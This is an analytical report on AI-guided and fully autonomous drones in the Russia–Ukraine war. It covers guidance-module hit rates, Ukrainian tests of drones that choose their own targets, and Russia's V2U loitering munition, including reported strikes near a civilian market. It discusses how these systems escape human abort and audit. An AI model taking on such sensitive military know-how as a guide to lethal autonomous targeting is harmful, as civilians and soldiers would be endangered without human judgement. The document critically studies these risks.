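CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, and that crews often needed only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

If each drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number of drones per hit is 1 divided by that chance, or 6.7 drones at 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. Needing eight or nine drones implies a success rate of 11 to 13 per cent, close to the bottom of the CSIS range. CSIS also describes the gain as three to four times, but that fits only a starting rate of about 20 per cent, since a rise from 15 to 75 per cent is fivefold.

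Hit rates without guidance vary widely between crews. A Ukrainian official quoted in Reuters' *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, from November 2024, put them at 30 to 50 per cent for most FPV units and as low as 10 per cent for new pilots. A unit that hits 40 per cent of the time needs 2.5 drones per target. Guidance would roughly halve that number, and would cut a novice crew's by more than four-fifths. Much of the benefit therefore goes to inexperienced pilots, who can learn to use a module in a day or less.

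The same official predicted hit rates of around 80 per cent for AI-guided drones, months before CSIS reported 70 to 80 per cent. CSIS interviewed officers and the firms that sell the modules, so its range may partly reflect the makers' expectations. DroneXL (2026), summarising the New York Times investigation, later gave a similar hit rate of over 70 per cent for the Bumblebee, an AI-guided attack drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

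NORDA told Military & Aerospace Electronics in 2026 that its latest update had achieved 93 per cent "mission effectiveness" in more than 1,000 combat reports, a figure that the magazine's *Palladyne AI and NORDA Dynamics plan integration of swarm and terminal-guidance autonomy* marks as company-reported. Its meaning depends on which flights the firm counted. If 60 of every 100 drones got close enough to lock on, and 93 per cent of those hit, the success rate would be 93 per cent per lock but 56 per cent per launch. Hits can also be hard to confirm. NORDA's chief operating officer told Reuters in 2024 that jamming around valuable targets often prevented visual confirmation. He said three tanks had definitely been destroyed and cited many strikes on supply targets.

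The modules reduce the cost per hit even if the true gain is modest. CSIS put the price of The Fourth Law's module at 50 to 100 dollars. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported in 2025 that a complete drone with the TFL-1, the Vyriy-10-TFL-1, cost about 450 dollars, and that the makers claimed two to four times the effect for 10 per cent more money, which implies a price of about 410 dollars without the module. At a 15 per cent success rate, the unguided drone would cost about 2,700 dollars per hit. The guided drone would cost 600 dollars per hit at a 75 per cent success rate, or 1,500 dollars at 30 per cent.

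A guidance module that adds a tenth to a drone's price pays for itself once it raises the success rate by a tenth, for example from 15 to 16.5 per cent. An army that counts only drones per hit therefore has good reason to buy guidance software that works badly, but this calculation leaves out whatever the drones hit when they miss their targets.

Guidance should reduce accidents by reducing misses. At a 15 per cent success rate, crews miss 5.7 times for every hit, while at 75 per cent they miss once for every three hits. Guidance would then increase unintended engagements per target only if a guided miss were more than 17 times as likely as an unguided one to strike something nobody chose. For a skilled unit that starts at 40 per cent, the threshold falls to 4.5 times.

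A miss by a guided drone is probably more dangerous than a miss caused by jamming, because a jammed drone mostly comes down in a field, whereas a drone whose lock has slipped flies into whatever the software is now following. I know of no figures that show whether it is 2 or 20 times more dangerous. The calculation also leaves out strikes on the wrong truck that crews report as successes, and it assumes that an army won't attack more often when each hit costs less.

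### What has changed since May 2025

One manufacturer was less optimistic than CSIS. The Institute for the Study of War's 2025 assessment quoted the manufacturer calling guidance software "raw", and the manufacturer had already given Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko a fuller account in *Robot war is delayed*. Guidance worked normally on fixed-wing attack drones that fly long distances, the manufacturer said, but quadcopter crews often struggled to get close enough to lock on. The software coped poorly with moving targets, and FPV cameras were not good enough to recognise anything at 500 metres.

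Two months earlier, CSIS had given 1 km as the average recognition distance in combat. Both accounts may be right, but for different equipment. CSIS noted that cheap, low-resolution analogue video was still common on FPV drones. Their cameras also have a wide field of view for steering, so a truck half a kilometre away is only a few pixels across.

Soldiers gave Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko mixed reviews of the modules. One operator considered guidance weak against jamming, because a jammer could stop the drone before it got near the target, but useful when hills or the curve of the earth blocked the signal. His view is nearly the opposite of how the modules are usually marketed, as a defence against jamming. Given CSIS's description of Russian jamming, he might be right. Some Russian jammers protect a valuable object within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and a drone that locks on from 500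 metres gets past those. Others cover much larger areas, where the pilot loses the drone long before it can lock on. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces says Ukrainian jammers add to the problem.

Some modules have a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed zone, so the pilot can look for a target if the drone reaches an unjammed area beyond it.

By late 2026 the complaint about cameras was much weaker. The range of NORDA's modules had grown from 400 metres to 2,000 by the summer of 2025, if the company's figures are right. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал reported that The Fourth Law gained official approval in July 2026 for a night version of its Lupynis drone with a thermal camera. A soldier quoted in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026) said that the pilot may not even see the target when the AI detects it from a kilometre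 away and is already guiding the drone.

Moving targets also seem to be less of a problem, at least on a test range. Both NPR and The New York Times watched drones chase a car that was driving away, and the SUV's driver could not shake off the drone in half an hour of turns. But the Times notes that the test was easy because it took place in daylight at low speeds, with no power lines or branches in the way and a single vehicle that never left the camera's view. Neither test included traffic, where a lock is most likely to jump between vehicles.

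Getting close enough to lock on remains difficult. In October 2026, NPR still gave the TFL-1's lock-on distance as 500 metres. Guidance is more clearly useful at distances that cable can't easily cover. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the drone maker Vyriy, said in 2025 that cable worked for 10 to 20 km and guidance for long flights. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a Vyriy drone with AI terminal guidance that reportedly hit Russian supply targets 110 km away.

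The software's quality is also hard to judge because it changes so quickly. One developer told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that he issued an update every few weeks. The makers of VGI-9, a widely used module, counted more than 40 Ukrainian teams working on guidance and complained that many rushed to show the army products that were not ready for combat. The makers compete with those teams, so they have an interest in saying this, but it fits what soldiers reported. It also means that some crews learned a module's faults by using it in attacks.

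### How many there are

According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. More were probably in use, because drone makers also bought modules directly. NORDA told Reuters in late 2024 that it had sold drone makers more than 15,000 copies of its software and delivered over 10,000.

The number of modules grew several times over in 2025. By the end of the year, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules to frontline units, The New York Times reported. The Pentagon was providing 33,000 guidance kits from the software firm Auterion, according to UNITED24 Media. Janes reported that manufacturers in Germany were building Auterion's computer into FPV drones for Ukraine. Dwarf Engineering had orders for 5,000 modules a month.

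Together these come to about 140,000, or 3 to 4 per cent of the 4 million drones that Ukraine said in 2024 it could build in a year. The real share was higher, since this total leaves out The Fourth Law, VGI-9, TAF and ZIR, though not every module shipped ends up in an attack. According to the Times, drones under full human control were still far more common at the end of 2025 and caused most of the wounds.

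The available figures for 2026 cover all drones together. Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that the ministry's procurement agency ordered 5.5 times the number of drones it had ordered over the same months of 2025, and received almost 3.7 times the number. Deliveries therefore rose by almost 270 per cent, not the 370 per cent in the headline. If supplies of guidance modules grew only as fast as those deliveries, Ukraine would receive roughly half a million modules in 2026. This is a guess based on a partial count, but it gives an idea of the order of magnitude.

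In 2025 Azhnyuk told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that he expected most frontline drones to carry systems like his within six to nine months. In June 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) still described drones that people flew by hand, with neural networks recognising objects and steering the last part of the flight. Vivdych reported that by September most of the National Guard's drones were controlled by cable, so Azhnyuk's prediction was unlikely to hold in that force. Modules also reach units unevenly. Ukraine's Arms Monitor found that many soldiers had no experience with them because their units had never received any.

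### After the lock

After a person has picked a lawful target, the drone may still miss, someone else may move into danger, or the pilot may want to stop the attack but have lost the link to the drone.

A soldier with the call sign Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that a gust near the ground can carry the drone off course, and that the software cannot then bring it back for a second pass. A pilot with a working link can pull up and try again. Even without such a miss, crews expect the drone to land within what CSIS calls a "reasonable impact radius", close enough to damage a tank but not always on the part they would have chosen. In a field, that error only reduces the damage to the tank, but in a village street the drone can hit the house next door.

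Bystanders are a harder problem because the software steers towards one object and does not assess what is around it. In the 18 seconds a 500-metre run takes, a person can walk 25 metres and a car at 50 km/h can travel 250. A van can pull up beside the target, or the target can drive into a crowd, so a judgement the pilot made correctly at lock may no longer hold at impact.

A longer lock distance makes this worse. From 2,000 metres, the drone needs 72 seconds to reach its target, and the same car covers a kilometre in that time. The pilot also chooses from a smaller, blurrier picture. The soldier who praised AI for seeing targets the pilot may not see had identified a real advantage in combat, but a pilot who approves a square around something they can't make out is relying on the software's label. The system is still nominally terminal guidance, but the software has done much of the identifying.

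Pilots can call off an attack as long as the link works. In NORDA's test, the pilot took back control just before the drone reached the SUV's windshield, and did so again on the next dive. Dwarf Engineering's module has a function that cancels the attack at the last moment. VGI-9 allows slight corrections after lock, but CSIS notes that this is possible only if communication is still available.

That condition often fails, because crews use guidance where they expect to lose the link. The Times describes a Bumblebee attack near the village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. The pilot, Lipa, and his navigator checked the image of a warehouse against a map and agreed it was the target. Lipa flipped a switch and the drone dived. It lost its connection on the way down, carried on, and exploded against an outside wall. Nobody could tell whether it had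 hurt anyone. If a civilian had walked out of the door during the dive, the crew could not have stopped the attack.

How long a crew spends in that position depends on where the jammer cuts the link and where the drone locks on. If a drone flying at 100 km/h locks on 500 metres from the target and loses its link at 300 metres, the pilot has about 7 seconds to change their mind, then 11 seconds in which they can't intervene. If it locks on at 2 km and loses the link at 1.5 km, the pilot has 18 seconds, followed by 54 in which they can't intervene.

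Firms advertise modules that continue an attack if the drone loses contact with its operator after locking onto a target. A module that broke off the attack would be little use against jamming. TAF promised in June 2025 that its module would take control when communication failed and strike "Alone. Without you", Kyiv Post reported. A drone that TAF and The Fourth Law released in July 2026 finishes its attack after lock even if the operator loses the link, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026).

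Armies have long used weapons they can't call back, such as artillery shells. A shell fired at a target 20 km away spends about a minute in the air and may land tens of metres off. A guided drone that a pilot locks onto a truck from 500 metres is probably safer than the shell for anyone nearby. It is less safe than a fibre-optic drone, whose pilot can turn away until the last second. Whether it is safer than an ordinary radio drone depends on the jamming. Both pilots can abort while the radio link holds, but if the link breaks, the ordinary drone usually crashes while the guided one keeps going.

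## Ukraine's tests of drones that choose their own targets

A drone with a guidance module can finish an attack alone, but only after a person has picked the target. In 2024, Ukrainian forces apparently tested drones that chose their own targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the test to a reporter in 2026, and New Scientist published his account on 10 June in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*.

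### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

The Ukrainian military ran the test near the eastern towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*. Ten quadcopters were to fly 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switch to what Kokhanovskyy calls "Terminator mode". In that mode, a recognition model on each drone searched a set area for targets, and the drone attacked what the model found.

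In AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy says there was "no connection to the drone at all", so nobody could watch or intervene. He also says that "everything it sees will be killed", which presumably means every object of a type the software had learned to detect. Those types probably included people, though soldiers standing beside a truck could also have died in a strike aimed at the truck.

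Pilots then flew ordinary drones over the area to inspect the results. Tom's Hardware quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Those results account for at most three of the ten drones. If the soldiers were next to the truck, a single drone could have done all the damage. The other seven to nine may have crashed, found nothing, or hit something the pilots did not notice. There is no public record of what happened to them, and they matter more for judging accidents than the drones that hit.

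Whether the test was a first depends on which earlier cases are counted. New Scientist's article, as dev.ua summarises it, mentions reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones were finding and attacking targets unaided, though the targets were vehicles, not infantry. A United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but it did not establish that one had chosen and killed a person. Kokhanovskyy's account is more specific, and Smith says in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that, if accurate, it would be the clearest public account so far of such drones killing people.

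### One man's account

Every report of the test relies on Kokhanovskyy's statements, which UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* described in August 2026 as still the only evidence. Kokhanovskyy, a former professional gamer and games entrepreneur, co-owns Aero Center, the drone firm that supplied the technology. The military ran the test, so he is probably repeating what soldiers told him about the result. Kyiv has not confirmed his account. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), thinks it is unlikely to, since Ukraine officially fields no such weapons.

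Other outlets changed some details when they repeated the story, though Kokhanovskyy remained the only witness. "A couple of soldiers" became two dead Russians in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) and several in dev.ua's English text. *Line Crossed?* also said Kokhanovskyy had "confirmed" the killings, although he was the one making the claim.

Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in drones that work, and he wants Ukraine to relax its rules. But if he had invented a success, he would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck from ten drones, and he says the project has not advanced since. The mid-2024 date is also plausible, because Ukraine had demonstrated drones with machine vision a few months earlier, in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Yet in 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer was still complaining that FPV cameras could not recognise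 anything at 500 metres. The drones could well have searched an area by themselves in mid-2024 but done it badly.

Mako points out that a drone without a link leaves little evidence, because there are no operator logs or video feeds to check afterwards. The pilots who inspected the area did have video, so pictures of the aftermath probably existed, but nobody has published them. They would not prove much, because artillery and piloted drones were killing soldiers on that front every day, and a picture of a body does not show which weapon killed the person, let alone how it chose its target. A recording from one of the ten drones or an unexploded drone with its software intact would be better evidence.

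The test probably took place, but it is less certain that the software picked out the soldiers who died. Ten drones are also too few to establish a low accident rate. A weapon that had accidents in 26 per cent of launches would still get through ten launches without one about 5 per cent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). So even if none of the ten drones hit anything it shouldn't have, an accident rate of up to about a quarter could not be ruled out at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

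### An area and a time in place of a target

In Terminator mode, the people in charge chose an area and a time instead of a target, and judged that only enemy soldiers would be there. Armies have long relied on similar reasoning when they fire artillery at ground they cannot see.

The American directive on autonomous weapons allows this kind of control in principle. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The ten quadcopters had no link to an operator, so their only safe option was to stop.

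Mako writes that the law of war requires human judgement about distinction (telling fighters from civilians), proportionality (weighing expected harm to civilians against military gain) and precaution (taking steps to avoid that harm). When people control a weapon only by limiting where and when it operates, they must make all these judgements before launch, and the judgements must stay correct until the last drone has struck or come down.

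The drones might search the wrong area. Flying 3 km in ten minutes means a speed of only 18 km/h. If a drone flew at that airspeed, could not measure its position, and began searching when a timer ran out, a headwind of 18 km/h, a gentle breeze, would hold it over its launch site. It would then search for people where its own crew was. Satellite positioning or visual navigation would correct for the wind, but spoofed satellite signals could still send the drone to the wrong place. The reports do not include how the ten quadcopters found their search area or what triggered the switch.

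People also move during the ten-minute approach. In that time, someone on foot can cover about 800 metres and a car at 50 km/h more than 8 km. If the area was last checked half an hour before launch, the information is 40 minutes old when the search begins. By contrast, a pilot who locks on from 500 metres and then loses the link relies on a picture no more than 18 seconds old.

Ukrainian troops were the most obvious people who might enter the search area by mistake. Near the front, a scouting party or neighbouring unit may be ahead of its position on the map, and the label "person" applies to soldiers of both armies. The crew would have needed every nearby unit to know about the search area and stay out of it until the drones' batteries ran out.

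Civilians often stay in towns near the front, and they may not know that an army has declared an area empty. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that some experts nonetheless argue that AI weapons are safer than bombs and shells, which cannot detect what they are about to hit. That is true if the software can tell a civilian from a soldier. If it attacks every person it detects, its accuracy makes wrongly declaring an area empty much more deadly.

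A shell that kills anyone within 30 metres covers roughly 2,800 square metres, or 0.28 per cent of a square kilometre. Ten such shells falling at random in a square kilometre would have about a 3 per cent chance of killing a particular civilian there. If ten drones searched the same area for people and their software had even a 30 per cent chance of detecting that civilian, the danger would be about ten times greater than from the shells.

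A careful commander can reduce these risks by choosing remote ground, checking it just before launch and warning other units. These steps don't protect a soldier inside the area who is wounded or tries to surrender. The law forbids attacking such people, and a soldier may be wounded or decide to surrender after the drones have left. Soldiers in this war do surrender to drones, but in Terminator mode nobody would see them do it. In May 2023, a Russian soldier near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian quadcopter, and its pilots guided him to their lines.

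Sending ten drones adds to the problem, because the first strike may wound people whom the next drone then finds. A wounded man on the ground and a healthy one taking cover can look much the same from above. The second strike could therefore be unlawful even if the judgement that only enemy soldiers were present was correct.

This kind of control also makes accidents harder to define, because whether a strike is an accident depends on what the commander intended. If a commander orders an attack on one truck and the drone hits another, that is plainly an accident. If the order covers everything in an area, a strike on either truck is intended, and only strikes on protected people, friendly forces or objects outside the area count as mistakes. An army could report few accidents with such a weapon simply because it gave very broad orders.

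### The trials in Crimea

A more senior source has described later Ukrainian tests, but in less detail. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Kramer (2026) interviewed Mykhailo Fedorov at the end of July, just after Fedorov lost his post as defence minister. Fedorov said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. It was not yet in mass production.

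Fedorov was in a good position to know, and he spoke under his own name. He may also have had an interest in the weapon, since he listed it among the technologies he might work on if he joined a private company. The interview does not give the number of drones, the size of the areas they searched or the kinds of target they chose.

No one had reported any deaths from these tests, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer*, but that is weak evidence that the drones were safe. Ukraine was already attacking Crimea heavily, and its targets that summer included rail bridges, oil depots and power infrastructure, according to PBS. A few days after Fedorov's interview, an overnight Ukrainian attack killed three people on the peninsula, according to PBS's *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9* (2026). Nothing links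 those deaths to the new drone, but if it did kill someone, news reports would probably not identify the drone. Even the Ukrainian military might not know, because a drone with no link to its crew cannot show them what it struck.

Unlike the front near Chasiv Yar, Crimea has hardly any Ukrainian soldiers for a drone to hit by mistake, but around two million people live there. The risk to them would depend largely on the target. An oil depot doesn't move, so a commander can draw a small area around it and study it for days, although people work there. Trucks on a public road would require a much larger area with constant civilian traffic.

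Commanders can also limit the types of object that a drone may attack. In 2026 Fedorov's aides said that Ukraine's technology focused mostly on identifying military equipment rather than soldiers, according to *Enter the Killer Robots*, a New York Times profile reprinted by The Caspian Post. A drone that looks only for air-defence launchers may still kill people standing near one, but it does not search for people. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar distinction in 2021, when it urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation.

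Ukraine could cross that line without difficulty. The defence ministry has opened a library of more than five million annotated battlefield videos to companies from allied countries that want to train AI models. Some of the footage shows how people run or hide as a drone approaches.

### Pressure for wider use

Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine's ban on using AI in the final stage of attacks on people has held up his project, and he thinks the rules should change. He is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, whereas a drone with a guidance module needs a person for every step but the last. If all 64 interceptors reached their targets within the same minute, a single operator would have less than a second for each approval.

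Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a faster machine. His criticism applies most strongly to hurried approvals like these. Someone who studies an area for an hour may well exercise more judgement than an operator who approves a target every second, but their assessment goes out of date as soon as people move. Hoskins also expects a country fighting for its existence to use whatever means it has.

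Fedorov argues that machines should do the fighting wherever possible to save Ukrainian soldiers. He told The New York Times that only autonomous weapons could provide security and that "the risks are not as high as you think". Outsiders cannot check his claim about the risks without a count of what the test drones hit.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will lead to humans no longer choosing targets at all. Mako thinks commanders may come to see removing people from the decision as a practical necessity before anyone formally approves it. Ukraine's record so far only partly supports this fear. Kokhanovskyy's firm did not repeat its test in the following two years, despite heavy jamming and a shortage of pilots, but the Crimea trials went ahead.

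In October 2026 Ukrainian officers still said that people make the decisions about lethal force, while developers warned that autonomous weapons were getting closer, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026). In a defence ministry trial that September, each drone had to fly 2 km, detect and lock on to a moving light armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it without a pilot at the controls. InternetUA reports that six of the seven designs passed by hitting at least two times out of three. A drone that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. The published conditions mention no other vehicles, so the trial did not test whether a drone could choose the right target.

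The ministry said that AI makes strikes more effective but that a person decides on their use. That could describe a pilot choosing a particular vehicle for a drone with a guidance module to hit, or a commander launching ten drones into an area and leaving them to choose the targets.

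## Russia's V2U drone

In February 2025, Russian forces in Ukraine's Sumy region began using the V2U, a loitering munition that chooses its own targets, according to Ukrainian accounts. By May 2025, Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 V2Us a day, compared with the ten drones in Ukraine's test near Chasiv Yar. Ukrainian specialists were by then taking crashed V2Us apart. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, had first spotted the drone in September 2024 at a celebration for tank crews in the Russian city of Kazan, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025).

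### What the teardown found

The HUR published its findings on 9 June 2025 on War&Sanctions, its portal about the parts in Russian weapons. In the release, the HUR described the V2U's key feature as "its ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

The V2U is a propeller-driven aircraft with a wingspan of about 1.2 metres and a warhead of about 3 kg, according to Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons*. Its camera feeds an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a newer model in the same family as the Lancet's computer. Interfax-Ukraine reported that the HUR found only one satellite receiver and took this as a sign that Russia had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. The drone presumably navigates visually instead,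 using photographs of the terrain stored on a 128-gigabyte drive. A downward-pointing laser sensor may help by measuring the drone's height. Estimates of the electric version's range run from 40 to 80 km, and a petrol version can fly at least 100 km.

In spring 2025 the V2U could attack without a pilot, but the one the HUR examined also had a mobile-phone modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian operator. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* points out that a Russian pilot could use the modem to take over and fly the drone like an FPV, over Ukraine's own phone network.

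As with the Lancet, the computer is evidence that the drone could run recognition software, not that the software chose anything. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), Kateryna Bondar writes that the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available object detector from 2020, and that it recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". These two statements are hard to reconcile, because a YOLO detector gives every object it marks a class label.

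### From launch to dive

The crew loads the terrain photographs and launches the V2U from a catapult. Published accounts do not describe what else the crew sets, but it must at least give the drone a destination. The drone flies there by visual navigation. The detector marks objects in the video, the software selects one, and the drone dives on it almost vertically. The Institute for the Study of War reported in June 2025 that the drone detects, classifies and selects targets by itself and does not need an operator to authorise the strike.

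The V2U relies on its detector's label, rather than an operator's judgement, to classify a target. Russia's cheap Molniya drones use ordinary terminal guidance. Bondar notes that their software does not classify the target, which the operator has already done.

The last human decision also comes much earlier in a V2U attack than in an attack by a Ukrainian drone with a TFL-1 module, whose pilot makes it about 18 seconds before impact. Ukrinform's *Ukraine's forces shoot down Russia's new AI-powered drone in Donetsk region* gives the V2U's flight time as up to an hour. At 50 km/h, a V2U would reach an area 25 km away half an hour after launch.

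According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in several sectors of the front, in test groups of two to six. That would be 900 to 1,500 a month, compared with roughly 400 Lancet launches in September 2025 by Bondar's figures. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", gave the same estimate in a post on 16 May, and the Institute probably took its figure from him. Beskrestnov works closely with the military and has inspected recovered V2Us.

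### Coloured wings

On 18 May a Ukrainian specialist observed six V2Us flying together, each with wings of a different colour. Beskrestnov thinks the colours let the drones recognise one another and stay in formation. Drones in a group usually exchange positions by radio, which an enemy can jam or trace, but recognising wing colours requires only a camera and software that can distinguish them.

Bondar describes six or seven drones flying in staggered layers, each with others in view. If air defences shoot one down, the rest take evasive action and then regroup. She cautions that the role of the colours is inferred from photographs and observed flights. The HUR did not address it in its release, and Long War Journal notes that the drones could presumably have communicated through their modems or by Wi-Fi. V2Us without modems have since been found, which makes the visual explanation more plausible.

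Recognition by colour needs enough light for the camera, and it lets a drone see where its neighbours are but not which targets they have selected. Unless the software has some rule for dividing up targets, several drones could dive on the same car. Seven drones running the same detector would also tend to make the same mistake about the same scene, so they could not reliably check one another's identifications.

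### The market at Velykyi Burluk

Beskrestnov reported the best-known V2U attack on 24 May 2025. According to Long War Journal's summary of his account, seven drones detected a cluster of vehicles near a depot of the Ukrainian parcel company Nova Poshta in the village of Velykyi Burluk, Kharkiv region, and people at a nearby market. The drones formed a circle and then dived. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* calls it an attempted strike. Neither article gives a casualty figure, and Long War Journal's pictures show painted wings, not the attack.

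Bondar goes further and writes that the drones deviated from a preplanned mission after detecting the vehicles and civilians. Only the Russians who launched them knew the plan. Someone on the ground would see seven drones circle and dive whether the drones had deviated or the crew had chosen the village and programmed the circling beforehand. A pilot might also have been involved, since Bondar reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July, after this attack, still carried modems.

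In late September 2025, Ukrainian outlets, again citing Beskrestnov, reported that V2Us could now work without any link and had attacked groups of people, including at markets. The OECD's incident monitor collected these reports under the heading *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine*. Its summary, which is labeled as AI-generated, refers to harm but gives no place, date or number of victims. The reports of attacks at markets may refer only to the one in Velykyi Burluk. If so, six news articles and the OECD entry all rest on Beskrestnov's account of a single attack.

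Beskrestnov has handled the drones, and his descriptions of their parts match the HUR's, so he is worth taking seriously. But an investigator can learn how a drone works by examining its wreck and still not know why it dived on a particular car.

### Error, loose list or deliberate choice

If software did select the targets in Velykyi Burluk, it may have mistaken civilian cars for military ones, or it may have recognised them correctly and attacked because its developers had put cars on the target list. Long War Journal raises both possibilities. The crew may also have sent the drones to a busy village on purpose, knowing what the drones would find there.

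| Explanation | What could confirm it | Is it an unintended engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | Running the recovered software on pictures of the scene | Yes |
| Loose target list | The list of classes stored in the drone | Depends on what the commander meant to attack |
| Deliberate choice | The stored route or search area, or the crew's orders | No |

Even good software is likely to make classification errors at a parcel depot, where vans and people carrying boxes look like an army supply point. Calibre Defence points out that tanks and howitzers are fairly easy to recognise because little else looks like them. But a drone can hardly tell an army's civilian cars and vans from anyone else's without seeing soldiers get in.

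If 50 of every 1,000 vehicles in an area are military, and the software recognises 90 per cent of those but mislabels 5 per cent of the civilian ones as military, it will mark 45 military vehicles correctly and 47 or 48 civilian ones wrongly. More than half of its targets would be civilian, even though it labels 95 per cent of civilian vehicles correctly. The civilian share grows as military vehicles become rarer.

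The evidence for a loose target list came later and concerns Russian drones more generally. In September 2026 Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelensky, said that data from downed Russian drones included the names of objects their neural networks worked with, such as tank, car and locomotive. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT, quotes his remarks from the Ukrainian site STRANA.ua. He added that the Russians had taught a network what "Nova Poshta", a parcel company, looks like. If that label exists, an attack near a Nova Poshta depot looks much less like an error. But he seems to have been talking about Molniya drones, and most of the data was encrypted. It is also unclear from the quotation whether he found the company's name in the files or offered it as an example.

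A list that includes "car" also makes the error rate look too low, because every parked family car counts as a correct detection.

The V2U's camera serves its software whether or not anyone is watching, so its presence does not show that an attack was deliberate. Investigators usually treat a camera as a sign of intent. After a drone hit a supermarket in Chernihiv, the regional police chief argued that its video camera showed the attack was deliberate, the Kyiv Independent reported. Even so, deliberate attacks on civilians are common enough in this war that they should not be ruled out. Reuters' *Video shows drone attacking market vendor, Ukraine accuses Russia* describes footage from Kherson in which a drone chases a street vendor around a van and explodes as he dives for cover.

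These explanations can be true together. A commander who sends the drone over a village on market day, knowing that its software attacks cars, has not chosen a particular victim, but the result is not really an accident.

### A drone nobody watches

The V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link, according to Bondar. Removing the modem made the drone immune to jamming of its control link and kept its traffic off Ukrainian phone networks. It also meant that a pilot could no longer see an attack or call it off.

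When a V2U flies without a radio link, its crew learns only that it has not come back. It may have hit a truck or a market stall, been brought down by a Ukrainian interceptor, or crashed in a wood. A Russian reconnaissance drone could film the result, as Ukrainian pilots did after the test near Chasiv Yar, but it would need a working link, and the V2U is sent to areas where links fail. Russian troops can't report much either, since the V2U strikes behind Ukrainian lines. Without footage of their own, the Russians depend on what Ukrainians post online.

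A commander who launches V2Us without a link cannot calculate an accident rate. Every FPV drone attack produces video up to the last moment or close to it, so a reviewer can watch the footage to see whether pilots are hitting the wrong trucks. A thousand V2U launches without a link might produce no such recordings, and if a unit reported every missing drone as a successful strike, no one could use its own data to disprove the claim.

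Beskrestnov assumed in May 2025 that Russia was flying so many V2Us to train the software. Calibre Defence observed that this makes sense only if the Russians recover the drones or receive their data some other way. A drone that transmits nothing and explodes gives its developers very little data, because the explosion also destroys any recording of its mistakes. Ukrainian specialists who open an unexploded V2U may learn more about its last flight than the crew that launched it.

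Bondar describes a reconnaissance version of the V2U that, according to Ukrainian experts, carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. Its recordings would let developers compare what the detector marked with what was actually there, without putting anyone on the ground at risk. It is not publicly known whether they use it for that.

### What has changed in 2026

By April 2026 Bondar judged that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system and that it was still developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. The newer drones have no modem, so nobody controls them after launch. The missing modem alone does not show that they choose targets, because a drone with visual navigation and no link could also fly to a fixed point and dive there, as a cruise missile does. The claim that they choose targets depends on the recovered software and on observed attacks,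 and the evidence about the attacks is thin.

It is unclear how many V2Us Russia launches in 2026, as the figure of 30 to 50 a day is a year and a half old. In September, Beskrestnov still named the V2U as one of two Russian drones that work autonomously. The other was an upgraded Molniya, the type that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July.

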